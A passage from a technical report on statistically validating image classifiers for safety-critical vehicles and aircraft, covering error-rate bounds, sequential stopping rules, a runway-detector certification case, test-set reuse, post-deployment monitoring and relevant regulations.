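Both rows have the same classifier, estimate and number of labels, so the verdicts differ only because of the sampling design. The failure means that the evidence is too weak to rule out a λ above 1.5%, not that λ is above 1.5%. With about 1,250 randomly sampled labels and the same estimate, the classifier would just meet the limit.

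Both bounds use the normal approximation, which is too optimistic when a sample contains so few errors. If the true λ is 1.03%, the approximate bound falls below it in about 11% of random samples and 13% of stratified ones, instead of the intended 5%.

Exact bounds are higher. Ten errors in 1,000 random images give an upper bound of 1.69%. For the stratified sample, the testers can split the 5% risk equally between the strata, calculate an exact bound for each, and add the results. With 1, 15 and 30 errors in the three strata, this gives about 2.1%. This is pessimistic because it assumes that all three error rates are at their upper limits at once, but it shows that a bound of 1.37% leaves little margin.

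The result also depends on the profile. If snow, glare and hidden signs make up 1.5% of use instead of 1%, the stratified bound rises to 1.58% and the classifier fails. Before accepting a narrow pass, the assessor should ask the testers to vary these shares. The testers should also simulate their sampling design with plausible error rates to see how often the bound falls below the true λ.

### When testers may stop labelling

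The simplest rule is to fix the number of labels in advance, with enough labels to give a good classifier a reasonable chance of passing. Under an exact test with 1,000 random images and a limit of 1.5%, a classifier passes only if it makes at most eight errors. One with a true λ of 1.03% would pass only about 30% of the time. To give it a 90% chance, the testers need about 4,900 random labels.

*Sequential tests* often need fewer labels because testers can decide early when the results are clear. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that compares two possible error rates. Suppose an error rate of 1.5% is unacceptable and 1% is comfortably good. The testers track how much more likely their results would be at 1% than at 1.5%. Each correct answer multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.985, and each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.015, or two thirds.

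The testers accept the classifier when the ratio reaches 18 and reject it when the ratio falls to about 0.105. These limits give about a 5% risk of accepting a classifier with a λ of 1.5%, and about a 10% risk of rejecting one with a λ of 1%. They accept after 571 correct answers plus 80 more for each error. For a classifier with a λ of 1%, the test needs about 2,500 labels on average, while a fixed sample with the same two risks needs about 4,300.

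An ordinary bound is not valid if testers recalculate it after every batch and stop as soon as it meets their target. To support the stricter claim that λ is below one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 images with no errors, 4,742 with one, 6,294 with two, or 7,752 with three. Each of these tests has a 5% risk of passing a classifier whose λ is exactly one in 1,000, but the risk rises to about 11% if testers stop at whichever one succeeds first. If they could keep labelling and testing indefinitely, such a classifier would eventually pass.

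Testers can make a simple correction for repeated checks by planning the number of checks and dividing the risk between them. With four checks at 1.25% each, the first requires 4,380 images without an error instead of 2,995. The validation report should therefore say how often the testers looked at the results.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, propose a stopping rule for finding errors economically. If a label costs c and finding an error is worth v, another label pays for itself only while its chance of revealing an error is above c / v. At $1 per label and $20 per error, the threshold is 5%. The method proceeds as follows:

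1. Score each image by 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to label i. The score is 0.18 if two labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 0.5 if both have 50%.
2. Have people label the images in order, starting with the highest score.
3. After at least 50 labels, stop when the share of errors among the latest 20 falls below c / v.

In one experiment, a network misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The method stopped after about 2,350 labels, having found 945 of these errors. The value of the errors found, minus the cost of labelling, was about $16,550, compared with $13,920 for labelling every image. But stopping only after 50 correct answers in a row would have raised this net value to $18,272, so the method stopped too early even by the measure it used.

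Thresholds from 1% to 5% all gave the same stopping point. An error rate measured on 20 labels can only be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, so each of these thresholds means stopping after 20 correct answers in a row. This explanation is simpler than that of Shen and colleagues, who attribute the result to sharp drops in the error rate.

The rule cannot show that λ is low. When it stopped, the classifier was still wrong on 251 of the unlabelled images, or about 3.3% of them. Even 20 correct answers on random images would only show that the error rate is below 14%. When the researchers selected images at random, the rule stopped after about 1% of the labels, because a classifier that is wrong 12% of the time often gets 20 in a row right. The researchers also warn that the error rate may not fall steadily if the pool contains adversarial images or separate clusters of errors. Developers can use the rule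 to decide when to stop looking for errors to fix, but they still need a separate sample to support a claim about λ.

### A runway detector that missed its limit

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) work through an aviation case that ends in a failure. Two of them worked at Xwing, which was developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their network finds the runway in camera images and marks its corners. In the illustrative safety analysis, failing to detect the runway is a "major" hazard that may occur at most once in 10,000 approaches.

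The developers had 45 flights for training and ten for tuning, and a separate team would keep 3,488 images from another nine for the final test. To estimate the failure probability, the researchers described the aircraft's position by its distance from the runway, up to four nautical miles, and its angle of descent, usually close to three degrees. An algorithm chose positions to simulate, used the results to predict where the detector would fail, and weighted those positions by how often an aircraft would be in them.

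After 33 rounds, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, which is 58 times the limit. The researchers had stopped the algorithm early on purpose, to show what an applicant can do after a failure. They suggest three steps:

- Use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it meets the limit in their example.
- Improve the network, but tell developers only the general characteristics of the failures. If they trained on the failed cases themselves, they might fit the network to the test.
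- Collect real flight data at the simulated test points, to check the simulator and the predicted boundary of failure.

Restricting the distance to two miles is reasonable but needs new evidence. Under the assumed distribution, about 18% of positions are farther away than that, and over 98% of the failures would have to occur at those positions for the closer ones to meet the limit. The researchers also chose the two-mile boundary after seeing where the detector failed, so an assessor should ask for a new set of test points within it.

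The real images can't by themselves support a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Images from the same landing resemble each other, so the 3,488 images amount to far fewer independent tests. If each of the nine flights contained one approach and the detector succeeded every time, its failure probability could still be as high as 28%. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the simulator.

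Another response to a failed test is to check the classifier's answers with simpler software. Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, tried this for three railway signs, each with two similar shapes at a particular angle. Their checker measures the shapes and rejects any answer that doesn't fit. On 45,472 generated images, it reduced the smallest network's false detections from 17,440 to one, but it also rejected 7,661 correct detections, about 19% of the total. The checker cannot recover signs that the network misses. The researchers made the images by pasting altered copies of a few sign pictures onto views from trains, so the results may not hold for real signs.

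### What makes a finished validation lapse

A validation result applies to one version of the classifier and one operational profile, and it depends on test images that played no part in the classifier's development. If any of these conditions stops being true, the result no longer holds.

Developers can spoil a test set without training on it, by using it to choose the best version of a classifier. Suppose they build 20 versions, each with a true λ of 1.03%, and test them all on the same 1,000 images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will typically make only about five errors. The developers would then report an estimated λ of 0.5%, with an exact upper bound of about 1.05%. Versions of one network usually share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

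Dmitriev and colleagues required a precision of 95% from their runway sign classifier, and reported over 99% on a combined set of simulated and real test images. But they had repeatedly tested the network, studied its failures and retrained it until it met the target on the simulated images. Only about 50 of the test images were real. Even 50 correct answers on new images would leave a possible error rate of 5.8%, which is too high to support a precision of 95%. They describe the real-world test as a demonstration of the concept, and an assessor should treat it that way.

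Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate team keep the final test images and record every change to them. All images from one landing should go into the same set, because otherwise the developers would train on near-copies of the test images. For road signs, all the frames from one drive past a sign should stay together.

After retraining, the old estimate no longer applies, but the labels are still valid because they describe the images, not the classifier's answers. If the developers have learned nothing from the test set, the testers can run the new version on it without paying for new labels. They must still repeat the adversarial search, because the new network may have different weaknesses. The same applies when engineers convert a network to run on the vehicle's computer, which often rounds the weights, so testers should test the converted version.

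Changes outside the classifier matter too. A new camera may produce different colours or compress images differently, and a change in the weather alone can push λ above the 1.5% limit. If snow, glare and hidden signs rise from 1% to 5% of use and clear light falls to 86%, the early classifier's λ rises from 1.03% to 2.62%. It would exceed the limit once these difficult images made up about 2.2% of use.

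### Monitoring with labelled samples

The car maker can track some of these changes without labels, for example by recording how often the wipers are on. Such records can warn of a change, but they don't measure how often the classifier is wrong. To measure that, testers need to label a new sample at regular intervals.

Suppose they label 1,000 random images a month and investigate if they find 18 or more errors. If λ stays at 1.03%, about 2% of months will give a false alarm. If λ doubles, they have about a 75% chance of noticing in the first month. If it rises only to 1.5%, the chance is about 25% a month, so they may take several months to notice. To detect slow changes, they should combine several months' results, using a rule that accounts for repeated checks.

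Marsigli and Lopez de Haro designed their combination of strata and unequal selection probabilities for this kind of monitoring, in which people label a whole batch at once and errors are rare. They chose fixed selection probabilities partly because methods that adapt after every label are hard to use with batch labelling. New conditions can make the classifier's confidence misleading, so testers should always select some images completely at random.

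Before the classifier goes into use, the assessor should also agree with the car maker on what happens after an alarm. For example, the car might stop using the classifier in snow until the testers have labelled a larger sample.

### What rules and standards require

Current rules describe the kinds of evidence developers need, but they generally leave developers and their assessors to decide the acceptable error rate and the number of labels.

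For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera system that misreads a sign in low sun. In 2022 it replaced the preliminary 2019 version, which Dmitriev and colleagues cite for scenario-based testing. Manufacturers have to look for hazardous scenarios, set their own criteria for acceptable risk and show that the remaining risk meets them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including on safety requirements, datasets and monitoring after release. Neither document sets a general limit on λ.

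In aviation, the rules are still in draft. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and had still not been answered in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a new draft of its technical guidance, which extends to systems that may operate without a person present.

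In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask applicants, including how developers selected and labelled their data, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and rare cases, and how operators will detect a drop in performance. The amount of evidence should match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. The questions are useful, but the paper gives no numerical error limits, so applicants must still use their own safety analysis to derive a figure such as one failure in 10,000 approaches.

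The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also protect the system against adversarial examples.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products covered by EU product laws. Cars, aircraft and trains fall largely outside the Act's direct requirements, because lawmakers left it to each sector's rules to include those requirements. The maker of a car with a sign classifier therefore has to follow vehicle regulations first, and the 2028 date alone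 doesn't provide an assessor with a test for accepting the classifier.
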